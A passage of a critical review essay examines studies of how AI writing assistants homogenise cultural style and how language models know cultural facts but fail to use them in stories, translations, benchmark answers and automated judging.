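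It is less clear which group moved more towards the other. The researchers compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other, using the similarity between the two countries' unassisted texts as the baseline. Suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American ones, and American texts 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian ones. The researchers conclude that AI pushes Indians towards American styles more than the reverse. However, both effects are small, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

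Both groups may simply have moved towards GPT-4o's own style, which could be somewhat closer to how Americans write. That would explain why Americans' writing also became more similar to Indians'. To check this, one could have GPT-4o write the same essays alone and measure whether the assisted essays moved more towards these than towards unassisted American ones. Agarwal and colleagues report no such comparison. Moving towards a chatbot's style is a different finding from moving towards American style, although an Indian writer who wants to sound Indian might find both equally unwelcome.

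Their finding on vocabulary is ambiguous in the same way. Without suggestions, Indians had a lower type-token ratio than Americans. With suggestions, the Indians' ratio rose to about the American level, while the Americans' hardly changed. Indians could have reached that level by adopting American habits or just by accepting the model's words.

### Telling Indian and American texts apart

In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to identify a writer's country from the text's embedding. It was right for 90.6% of unassisted texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60% with AI suggestions.

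The significance tests have a flaw similar to that of the test for pairs. The researchers used cross-validation, which splits the texts into parts (folds) and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the others. They ran t-tests on the accuracy scores for the folds, 20 per condition in the main analysis. But the folds share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. The researchers also don't mention keeping each person's four texts in the same fold. If they didn't, the classifier could have learned to recognise individual writers.

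The email result is more convincing, because each person wrote only one email. The percentages correspond to about 44 correct guesses out of 53 without suggestions and 39 out of 65 with them. If each email counts as one observation, the difference is nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Always guessing the more common country would have been right about 55% of the time in both conditions, so the assisted emails gave the classifier little information about the writer's country.

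Agarwal and colleagues see this as a sign of deep changes in style, since the emails contained no dishes or festivals for the model to replace. But emails also have many stock phrases, and the model's most common suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". Two emails that share these phrases look more alike even if the writers' own sentences remain distinctive.

The researchers also considered whether the suggestions had merely corrected Indians' grammar. They ran all the texts through the grammar checker LanguageTool, with its spelling rules turned off because it flagged Indian names as errors. Errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the fall was significant only for Americans. This makes it unlikely that grammar correction was the only cause. But a grammar checker can miss differences between varieties of English. One Indian participant, writing without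 suggestions, wrote "I used to worship goddess Laxmi" about something they apparently still do, which is a common usage in Indian English. If suggestions replace such phrases, a text can become less Indian while its error count stays the same.

### Diwali, biryani and Shah Rukh Khan

The paper's examples show the kind of detail a reader might miss in essays written with AI suggestions. An unassisted essay about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, describes earthen lamps and the worship of Lakshmi and of cows, while an assisted one mentions sweets, gifts and family gatherings and calls the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth". In an unassisted essay about biryani, a spiced rice dish, the writer describes cooking it in the style of the Malabar coast, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. The assisted essay praises its "rich flavors and spices"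 and the way it melts in the mouth.

The researchers chose these pairs and do not count how often such details disappeared. They write that specific activities such as bursting firecrackers were absent from the assisted Diwali essays, but the one they print mentions both fireworks and diyas (traditional oil lamps). Another assisted essay, about the new year festival Ugadi, has at least as much religious detail as its unassisted counterpart. It describes a ritual bath, prayers and a special dish that the family first offers to the gods. Suggestions clearly added generic phrases to some essays, but these examples don't show that assisted essays usually contained less about Indian culture.

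The paper opens with a drawing of an Indian user who means to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity, but accepts the suggestion of Sylvester Stallone instead. These are the Indian participants' actual choices:

| Choice | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |
| Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| An Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 23 of 36 |

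For the last row, the main text of the paper reports 16 of 36, a fall from 54% to 44%. But 16 is the number of different Indian names in the appendix. 23 people chose those names, so the share rose from 54% to 64%. Five assisted writers picked Shah Rukh Khan and two picked Stallone.

The result for sushi is also weak. If three people out of 60 would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would put all three in the larger, assisted group about 21% of the time. The share choosing Christmas barely changed. The researchers say the numbers are too small for strong conclusions. In this experiment, the model's Western suggestions did not noticeably change which figures and festivals Indians wrote about, even though the model wrote much of the text about them.

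Interviews suggest how an assistant can affect ideas as well as wording. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who watched replays of their writing sessions with an autocomplete assistant that favoured one side of an issue. It concludes that the writers had shifted from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's. People may recall a favourite film star more easily than an argument, which could explain why so few Indians seem to have changed their choice of star.

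### Suggestions from an Indian model

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained for Indian users causes less homogenisation, using 115 Indian participants and the same four writing tasks. Of these participants, 24 wrote alone, 36 used GPT-4o, and 55 used Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam built by further training a French model, Mistral. The instructions to Sarvam-M said that the user was Indian for 26 of the 55 and did not mention the user's country for the other 29. The group that wrote alone and the GPT-4o group are the same size as those in the earlier experiment, so they may be the same people.

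Without the instruction, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, although it usually suggested Diwali as the festival. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. With the instruction, all of its first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions were still generic or exotic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Studies of stories for different nationalities found the same pattern.

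The average similarity to unassisted Indian texts was 0.559 for GPT-4o, 0.575 for Sarvam-M and 0.578 for Sarvam-M with the instruction. Both Sarvam-M averages were statistically significantly higher than GPT-4o's, but the analysis did not account for each person having written four texts, so these small differences are uncertain. Adding the instruction to Sarvam-M made no significant difference.

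The GPT-4o figure is also evidence about direction. In the earlier experiment, assisted Indian texts had a similarity of roughly 0.51 to unassisted American ones, judging from the reported effect size. If both papers used the same embedding model, Indians who wrote with GPT-4o still wrote more like other Indians than like Americans.

### Warning writers about the model's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar autocomplete experiment, again using GPT-4o, in which 73 Indians and 76 Americans each wrote two short texts. Among participants who received no warning, the model wrote 51% of the Indians' text and 22% of the Americans'. The Indian share is close to the earlier 53%, but the American share is only about half the earlier 42%. Indians therefore relied on the suggestions more in both experiments,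 but the gap was larger in this one. Neither experiment can separate culture from language, because many Indians write English as an additional language, and earlier research by Buschek and colleagues (2021) suggests that non-native speakers find such suggestions more useful.

The main purpose was to test a warning, which was a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important work, family and religion are. One group saw the chart straight away, a second saw it after answering the questions themselves, a third saw it next to their own answers, and a fourth saw no warning. Only the group that saw the chart straight away relied significantly less on the model than the group without a warning (0.24 against 0.36). The researchers had expected the comparison with people's own answers to work best, but it worked no better than the plain chart.

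Texts by people who saw the chart straight away were also less similar to one another than those by people who saw no chart (0.46 against 0.53). But similarity was higher in the other two groups, at 0.58 and 0.60. Gao and colleagues used one-tailed tests for a decrease, which could not detect a rise. Vocabulary was no more varied in any group. There is therefore only weak evidence that such a warning makes people's writing more individual. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether suggestions made Indians' writing more American.

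### Whole emails in Japanese and English

Newer assistants often draft an entire message. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied such drafts with 86 employees in Japan and 89 in the United States, who wrote in their own languages. The researchers used anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between low-context communication, in which people state their meaning directly, and high-context communication, in which they rely more on hints and shared understanding. American communication is generally described as low-context and Japanese as high-context.

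Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor: a request for a favour, a disagreement and a refusal, in varying order. They wrote the first without AI. For the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, which was low-context for one email and high-context for the other. The score for each email is the number of high-context markers, such as apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words. Without AI, Japanese participants scored higher than Americans, as the researchers had predicted. The drafts then changed the average scores as follows:

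| Participants | With a low-context draft | With a high-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture, but the larger changes in score could simply be because those writers started further from the draft. On average, the draft supplied between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails. Suppose that a draft scores 8, and that one person's own emails score 12 while another's score 8.5. If both send the draft unchanged, the first person's score falls by 4 and the second's by only 0.5, because the second person's own emails were already close to the draft.

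Their statistical model fits this explanation. For each extra point in a writer's unassisted score, the change in score with assistance was 0.93 points lower, so the assisted emails retained very little of the initial differences between writers. Part of this would have happened even without assistance, because a single short email is an unreliable measure of someone's style.

The effect in the experiment is closer to the largest possible one than to the usual one, because the researchers generated drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and then chose the pairs that differed most. Drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, and those from English prompts averaged 7.8. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese is therefore likely to get a more suitable one than the low-context drafts in the experiment. The low-context request for leave,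 for example, came from an English prompt and was translated for the Japanese participants.

The analysis included only people who had asked for both drafts. Of the participants who completed the tasks, 97% of the Japanese but only 64% of the Americans had asked for both. Some of the Americans who had not said that they preferred to express their own feelings or did not trust AI with delicate matters. The average effect on all American participants would therefore have been smaller. The experiment still adds an important case to the Indian research, because Americans' style changed a great deal when the draft followed another culture's norms.

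### Supplying ideas or polishing them

An autocomplete suggestion can contain both an idea and the words for it, so the Indian experiments can't show which matters more. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) separated the two. It asked 318 native and 326 non-native English speakers to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class, each with a short explanation. One group worked alone. A second received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o for each metaphor. A third wrote their own metaphors and received suggestions only for the explanations.

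The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of all the others on the same topic in the same condition. Higher numbers mean less variety:

| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors were less varied when the AI suggested them, but about as varied as before when it suggested explanations. When the researchers also measured the explanations, texts in both AI conditions were more alike than those by people who worked alone. People can therefore keep their own ideas but express them more uniformly.

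Non-native speakers, who had 34 different native languages, wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when working alone. When AI suggested metaphors, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Dong and Yakura describe this as AI erasing the non-native speakers' advantage, but the gap did not shrink significantly in a direct test (p = 0.28). Their analysis accounted for the fact that each person wrote four metaphors.

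In the two AI conditions, 37% of non-native speakers chose to work with the model in their own language, and the model then translated the result into English. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who used English (0.421 against 0.427). Because people chose the language themselves, the two groups may have differed to begin with.

Independent readers also rated individual metaphors higher when the model had suggested ideas. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings for novelty and surprise rose by 4.8 points for native speakers and by 0.8 points for non-native speakers, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Ratings for aptness and explanation rose by between three and four points in both groups. Writers may therefore have good reason to accept suggestions even if these make the whole collection less varied.

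None of these experiments let participants ask a chatbot for changes to a draft, such as a more formal tone or more detail about a festival. At most, participants could choose a language or request new suggestions. People who can ask for changes might preserve more of their own style, or they might accept the first draft.

### Changes in published writing

Scientific papers offer a much larger body of text by people who chose whether and how to use AI. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) reports that the styles of native and non-native English-speaking researchers converged after ChatGPT's release, but only among those who used GPT for revision. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that people's writing varied less in complexity after the release in three datasets. The second finding is about variety in general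 and doesn't show that cultures became more alike.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) tests whether papers from other countries have become more like papers from the United States, measured by the similarity of their embeddings. After 2022, papers from other countries that showed signs of AI use moved closer to American papers than comparable papers without such signs did. The change was small, and average similarity was already above 0.8.

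American scientists also use AI, so the style of American papers is changing. The study also relies on keywords to identify AI-assisted papers. If AI tools add the same words to papers everywhere, papers with those words will resemble American papers written with AI, whatever their original style. As in the Indian experiment, it is hard to tell whether the writing is moving towards American style or the model's.

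Convergence in scientific English may also have begun before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that traces of authors' native languages have faded gradually as writing tools improved, including machine translation systems, which became much more fluent around 2016. If so, part of the difference between papers written before and after ChatGPT could come from this longer trend. The comparison with American papers found no such trend before ChatGPT's release, so a longer trend is less likely to explain its result.

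## Asking a model directly about what it gets wrong when writing

In one of the stories that Indian annotators reviewed, a model placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a war hero from the state of Manipur, at the Polo Ground. An annotator objected that the statue is at the Khongjom War Memorial. The model may never have learned where the statue is, or it may have learned this and still written something else. Developers need to know which, because they would have to supply missing information but could get the model to use information it already has. One way to find out is to ask the model where the statue is.

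Bhagat and colleagues took the errors that models made in their study of Indian stories and turned them into questions that make sense by themselves. They then checked whether the models could answer these questions, which they called TALES-QA.

### From marked passages to questions

GPT-4.1 wrote the questions for each marked passage from the story, the error category and the annotator's comment. The researchers told it to prefer one-word answers for factual and cultural mistakes, and multiple choice for clichés and oversimplifications. Sixty-one people then checked the questions. Of these, 44 were language experts from AI4Bharat, and the other 17 checked English questions about regions where they had lived. They judged whether each question was valid, had only one answer, had a cultural element and came with the right expected answer. They could rewrite questions that failed, and the researchers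 dropped any failed question that nobody rewrote.

The final set has 1,683 questions, 568 in English and 1,115 in 13 Indian languages. Annotators had marked 2,925 passages, so over 40% of those passages did not lead to a question in the set. Errors that are hard to reduce to a single answer probably dropped out more often, which would leave the set with too many questions about clear-cut facts.

Two people independently checked some of the questions. They gave the same verdict on validity for 85.2% of these questions and on the expected answer for 82.2%, but on whether the question had only one answer for just 68.5%. If each checker had accepted a random 80% of the questions as having one answer, they would have agreed almost as often (0.8² + 0.2² = 68%). Some questions therefore probably have several good answers. A model that gives a different good answer gets no credit, so this flaw is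 more likely to understate what models know than to overstate it.

### Scores on a model's own errors

Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the expected ones. These are the percentages correct, both for the whole set and for the questions that came from the model's own stories:

| Model | English, all | English, own errors | Indian languages, all | Indian languages, own errors |
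|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69.4 | 72.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2 | 71.2 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2 | 86.7 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| Average | 76.9 | 76.3 | 59.8 | 59.6 |

In English, the models correctly answered about three quarters of the questions about their own mistakes. From this, Bhagat and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the misrepresentations, and that models fail to apply what they know when they write stories. The evidence for this is weaker in Indian languages, where models got about 40% of the questions wrong. Aya correctly answered barely a third of the questions about its own errors.

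On average, models did no worse on questions based on their own errors than on the whole set. Gemini was an exception in English, scoring 8.3 points lower on its own questions. The 568 English questions came from six models, an average of about 95 each, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. Gemini's drop may be chance, or it may mean that the best model's remaining errors more often reflect real gaps in knowledge.

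The close match between the averages may mean that errors in stories have little to do with what a model knows. But the averages would also match if the questions tested something other than what went wrong in the story.

### Why flawed stories alone prove little

Models could answer 77% of the English questions even though annotators found faults in 88% of stories. These figures are compatible because each question tests a single fact, while a story in the study had about 69 culturally specific items on average. If a model got each item right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the probability of getting all 69 right would be 0.95⁶⁹, or about 0.03, so about 97% of stories would contain at least one error. Even with 99% accuracy on each item, about half of the stories would contain an error.

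A model that lacks 5% of the relevant knowledge, and uses the rest perfectly, could therefore produce errors in nearly every story. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the 97% somewhat, but the share of flawed stories still can't show that a model has knowledge it doesn't use. The scores on a model's own errors are much better evidence, because each question tests something the same model had got wrong.

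### How much guessing could contribute

Models can get some answers right by guessing. The English set has 80 true-or-false questions, 165 multiple-choice questions and 323 that require the model to supply a word or phrase. If every multiple-choice question had four options, random guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions and a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, for a total of 81.25 correct answers, or 14.3% of the set. However, two of the examples in the paper have only two or three options. If every multiple-choice question had two options, guessing would produce 122.5 correct answers, or 21.6%.

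Models that can answer more of the questions guess less often. If a model can correctly answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k) × g, where g is the score from pure guessing. An average score of 76.9% implies that k is between 71% and 73%, so guessing adds only about four to six percentage points.

This assumes that guesses are random, but the options sometimes reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a test with two options and 41% on a test with ten. The problem seemed worse when a language model had written the wrong options, as GPT-4.1 did for TALES-QA. But models do not always find such clues. Many open models scored only 50% to 55% on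 the true-or-false questions in *Macaron* (2026), a test of reasoning about many cultures.

Clues could also explain only part of the average model's score of 76.9%, which means about 437 correct answers. Even if the model had got all 245 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions right from clues alone, it would still have answered 192 of the 323 open questions correctly, or 59%. The models must therefore have had a good deal of the knowledge.

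### What else makes a question easier than a story

A direct question identifies the detail being tested. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4.1 included an example in which a character offers roses to the goddess Kali. The question derived from it is "Which flower is traditionally offered to Goddess Kali?", and the answer is hibiscus. The model can infer from the question that the choice of flower matters and that there is a tradition to follow, but a request for a story about a temple doesn't provide either cue.

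This leaves open whether the model failed to notice that the flower mattered or noticed and still produced the wrong one. It doesn't refute the conclusion that models fail to use their knowledge, since the roses will disappoint an Indian reader either way. Wu and colleagues' conversation test distinguishes the two explanations by scoring a model's awareness of a problem separately from its knowledge of the relevant custom.

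It is hard to turn a cliché into a good test question. In one story, a complex kolam, a South Indian floor drawing, showed that the woman who made it was educated. In the question based on this story, the model must choose which of two sentences presents a cliché, one where a kolam shows a woman's skill or one where it shows her education. A model can choose the second because it is the more sweeping claim, without knowing anything about kolams. Repeating a cliché also doesn't usually mean that a model lacks knowledge, so a correct answer shows little about why the model wrote it.

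Chance can produce a similar result. Suppose that a model is equally reliable in stories and when asked directly, getting each of 100 details right 80% of the time. Its stories will contain about 20 errors, and when asked about those 20 details, it will get about 16 right. To show that writing is harder for the model than answering, a study would also have to test the details that the model got right in its stories. It would also help to know how many questions a model answered correctly all five times, because an average of 80% could mean that it always gets the same 80% of questions right or that it gets every question right four times out of five.

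Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) compared short and long answers more fully in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, although their facts came from Wikipedia and were not specifically cultural. They asked 16 open models with up to 12 billion parameters for 3,000 facts, both one at a time and in longer questions that each covered five related facts. A model that gets a fact wrong both times probably lacks the knowledge, while one that gets it right alone but wrong in the longer answer has the knowledge but failed to retrieve it.

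Nearly every model was consistent on 73% to 78% of the facts, getting them either right or wrong both when asked directly and in a longer answer. Models got most of the other facts right when asked directly but wrong in the longer answer, so combining questions did lower accuracy. But every model was wrong both times more often than right both times. Together, these figures imply that more than half of the errors in longer answers concerned facts that the model also got wrong when asked directly. In TALES-QA, that share was only about a quarter in English. The Wikipedia study used smaller models and took half of its topics from rarely viewed pages, so missing knowledge should have been more common there.

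The same experiment suggests that accuracy may decline over the course of an answer. Models got 51.3% of the first facts right and 30.1% of the fifth, though this could be partly because the later facts were harder. Errors also clustered, with accuracy dropping from 45% to 24% after three mistakes in a row, perhaps because a model knows some topics better than others. A 1,000-word story leaves much more room for either effect than an answer with five facts.

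### The Igbo benchmark

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) found an even larger gap and drew almost the opposite conclusion. The researchers wrote 296 questions about the Igbo, whose language has roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria, and native speakers checked every question. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. Eight models answered each question by choosing from four options. For a sample of 59 questions, they also explained the answer in two to four sentences. The researchers posed the questions in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo.

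An Igbo linguist scored the explanations. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% right choices and 26.0% fully correct explanations. No other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching and that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language".

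The multiple-choice questions look too easy. In English, seven of the eight models scored over 96%, including two with only eight billion parameters, and the eighth scored low mostly because of blank answers. The wrong options may explain the high scores. Each represents a type of misunderstanding, such as a Western assumption or a practice of a neighbouring people. For a proverb about sharing resources first within the extended family, one wrong option recommends strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model can reject that as an unlikely message for a traditional proverb even if it has never seen the proverb.

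The low scores for explanations are less certain. The linguist scored cultural accuracy from 0 to 2, with 1 meant for partly accurate or superficial answers, but hardly ever gave a 1. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.062 over 177 answers, or 11 points in total. Its four fully correct answers account for eight of those points, so three answers must have scored 1 and the other 170 scored 0. Gemini's figures imply 46 fully correct answers, two partly correct ones and 129 zeros. Perhaps nearly all the answers that weren't fully correct were wrong. But the guidelines also told the linguist to choose the lower score when in doubt, and there was no second rater.

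Removing the answer options may also have made some questions unclear. One published sample, on what defines a good death in traditional Igbo thought, still contains the phrase "which of the following criteria". Without the list, a model has to guess what kind of answer would be suitable.

Gemini's results are some evidence that a model can have cultural knowledge and fail to use it. Its average score for cultural accuracy was 0.24 when the questions and instructions were in English and 0.78 when both were in Igbo. A model that can explain a custom in Igbo must have learned something about it, so a wrong explanation of the same custom in English is at least partly a failure to use that knowledge. The linguist may have scored answers in Igbo more generously, but that would probably have raised the other models' scores too. Six of the other seven models showed no significant change in accuracy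 when the question switched from English to Igbo, and the seventh got worse.

### Choosing the right translation and not using it

Translation provides a different test because the source text already contains the culturally specific item, so the model has to deal with it, whereas a model writing a story can avoid a difficult custom. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected sentences from novels such as *Don Quixote* and *The Great Gatsby*, covering 12 combinations of source and target language. For each cultural item, GPT-4o wrote a question with four possible translations. The researchers then compared a model's answers to these questions with its own translations of the sentences.

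In one Chinese sentence, the narrator describes women with the word *xinyan*, literally "heart-eye", and adds that nobody can change a woman's mind once she has decided. A model correctly chose "stubbornness" from four options, but it translated the word literally in its own version, which began "Women are all heart-eyed".

Seven open models produced better translations of sentences for which they had answered all the questions correctly. These translations scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale for how well they preserved the item's meaning in context. Yuan and colleagues see this as a benefit of cultural knowledge, though sentences with easy questions may also be easier to translate. Some translations were poor even when the model had chosen the right rendering, which the researchers call a knowledge-application gap.

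Their evidence of knowledge has the same weakness as the Igbo multiple-choice scores. The other options for *xinyan* were "eyes in one's heart", "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye", none of which fits a sentence about people who won't change their minds. The model could have chosen "stubbornness" from the context even if it couldn't have produced that meaning unaided.

To reduce the gap, Yuan and colleagues tried working in two stages. The model first listed the cultural items in the sentence, explained them and recommended translations. It then received its own notes and translated the sentence. The table of results appears to divide the scores by whether the model had chosen the right renderings, as the earlier analysis did. If so, the scores for contextual accuracy compare as follows:

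| Model | Right choice, one stage | Right choice, two stages | Wrong choice, one stage | Wrong choice, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.01 | 4.01 | 3.23 | 3.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.77 | 5.01 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.89 | 5.21 | 4.36 | 4.49 |

The three Qwen models improved more on sentences where they had chosen the right renderings, which fits the idea that the notes helped them use what they had already learned. But the gains were small, and Llama did not improve. Its scores for cultural adaptation fell in both groups, contrary to the paper's claim of consistent improvement. Part of the gain may also come from having more text to work with, since a general "thinking" mode raised the overall scores of other models by 0.09 to 0.18 points.

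### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Psychologists distinguish recognition, which is picking out the right answer when one sees it, from recall, which is producing it unaided. Using knowledge in free writing requires recall, but the writer also has to realise that the knowledge is relevant. The three studies compared different pairs of these abilities:

| Study | Recognition | Recall | Use |
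|---|---|---|---|
| Indian stories | 43% of the English questions | 57% of the English questions | stories |
| Igbo culture | multiple choice | short explanations | not tested |
| Translation | multiple choice | not tested | translations |

The Igbo explanations were answers to direct questions, so alone they can't show what happens when a model writes freely. They show that models often recognise an answer they can't recall. Most TALES-QA questions require recall, and the models answered many of those correctly. Both conclusions could be right. A model may have learned a lot about Indian festivals and fail to use it in a story, but have learned only enough about Igbo burial customs to eliminate wrong options.

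Other research also shows that models recognize correct answers much more easily than they recall them. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), models answered questions about pictures from African cultures significantly better when given answer options, and some smaller models scored below 10% without them. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), 18 open models averaged 0.67 when choosing details of myths from ten options but 0.26 when producing the details themselves. The researchers also probed the models' internal activations to find where this loss occurs.

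Newer models have improved more clearly at recognition than at recall. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about food cultures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% on multiple-choice questions but only 72.5% on yes-or-no questions. The researchers describe this as a failure to apply knowledge, but they concede that one format may be harder than the other. *MSQA* (2026) asked short cultural questions without answer options in 11 languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top model overall, answered 67.9% correctly. Even when asked directly, a strong model can lack or fail to recall nearly a third of such facts.

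A better test would use the same model and the same cultural details for direct questions and for stories. Researchers could ask about each detail several times without offering answer options, then have the model write several stories in which the detail is likely to come up. They would include details the model usually gets right, so that the test doesn't cover only errors. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should be wrong in both tasks, apart from lucky guesses. If it has the knowledge but doesn't use it when writing, it should answer the questions consistently well and make more mistakes in the stories. Researchers could also test whether the model notices a mistake by showing it one of its own passages and asking whether anything is wrong, without pointing to the detail.

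### When automated judges agree with native speakers

Such a test would produce thousands of texts, so researchers would like a model to score them. Uzor and colleagues compared the linguist's scores with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,238 explanations by the other seven models. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and partial credit for near misses:

| Quality scored from 0 to 2 | Linguist's average | Gemini's average | Same score | Weighted kappa |
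|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 59.8% | 0.11 |
| Cultural depth | 0.05 | 0.51 | 59.9% | 0.10 |
| Language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 90.9% | 0.83 |
| Suitability to the situation | 0.77 | 1.56 | 22.1% | 0.26 |

Gemini agreed closely with the linguist about language but gave far more credit for cultural accuracy than the linguist did. This is not surprising, because Gemini could fully explain only 26.0% of the answers itself and so often lacked the knowledge to mark others. For suitability, it ranked the answers much as the linguist did (a rank correlation of 0.88) but scored them about 0.8 points higher. With only one human rater, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from Gemini being lenient and how much from the linguist being strict. The agreement about language may also overstate Gemini's ability as a judge, since the smallest models often repeated the same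 few words when answering in Igbo, which is easy for any judge to penalise.

Results for other languages differ. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) studied Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Automated judges agreed moderately with native speakers about grammar and coherence (rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.33), but not significantly about whether the text was in correct Bashkir (0.16). In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 was mostly stricter than native speakers of ten African languages, whereas Gemini had been more lenient than the Igbo linguist. Because the direction of the bias varies, researchers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Cultural content seems to be a common weakness. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026)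 lists another study in which judges did worse than people, especially on cultural common sense.

Judges do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with the true result on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it compared them with one. Yuan and colleagues found a smaller benefit for literary translation, where a reference translation raised the rank correlation between the judge and human raters from 0.42 to 0.45 for contextual accuracy. The correlation between the two professional bilingual annotators who gave the human scores was also only 0.45, so there was little room for improvement.

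GPT-4o had the expected answers when it graded TALES-QA, so its scores are more trustworthy than Gemini's scores for Igbo explanations. But a story has no single reference text, and a judge that checks it against a list of known facts will miss errors the list doesn't cover.

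## When the model must work out the user's culture

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model had the relevant fact, but a question in Japanese wasn't enough to make it use it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, contrast this with Japanese speakers learning English, who often call pumpkins green but correctly say orange when asked about American ones.

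Quiz questions usually name the country they are about, but chatbot users seldom have a reason to mention theirs. The model then has to infer the user's culture from implicit cues, such as the language of the request, and adapt its answer, and it can fail at either step.

### Stating the country or leaving it implied

Veselovsky and colleagues gave models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local. For example, a model had to complete "A common name here is" with either George or Sergey. The questions covered names, cities and more general cultural topics, and the local languages were Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had four versions, shown here for Turkish:

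| Language of the prompt | No country stated | "I live in Turkey" added |
|---|---|---|
| English | no cue | explicit cue |
| Turkish | implicit cue | explicit cue |

The explicit-implicit gap is the model's score in English with the country stated, minus its score in the local language without it:

gap = P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + English question) − P(local answer | Turkish question)

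Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points in Bengali for the multilingual model Aya 8B. Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2 27B had a gap of 22 points, compared with 35 for the 9B version, and Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 20 points, compared with 37 for the 8B version.

Aya must have systematically preferred the American answers when asked in Bengali without the country stated. It scored 68 points lower there than in English with the country stated, so it got at most 32% right. A model that didn't know the answers and guessed, or always chose the first option, would have scored 50%, because the researchers presented each pair of options in both orders.

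However, the formula compares an English prompt that states the country with a local-language prompt that doesn't, so the change of language can also affect the result. Suppose a model scores 90% in English with "I live in Turkey" and 60% in Turkish without it, a gap of 30 points. If it scores 80% in Turkish with the sentence added, the missing cue accounts for 20 of those points and the change of language for the other 10. A model that reads Turkish poorly could have a large gap even if it was good at picking up implicit cues.

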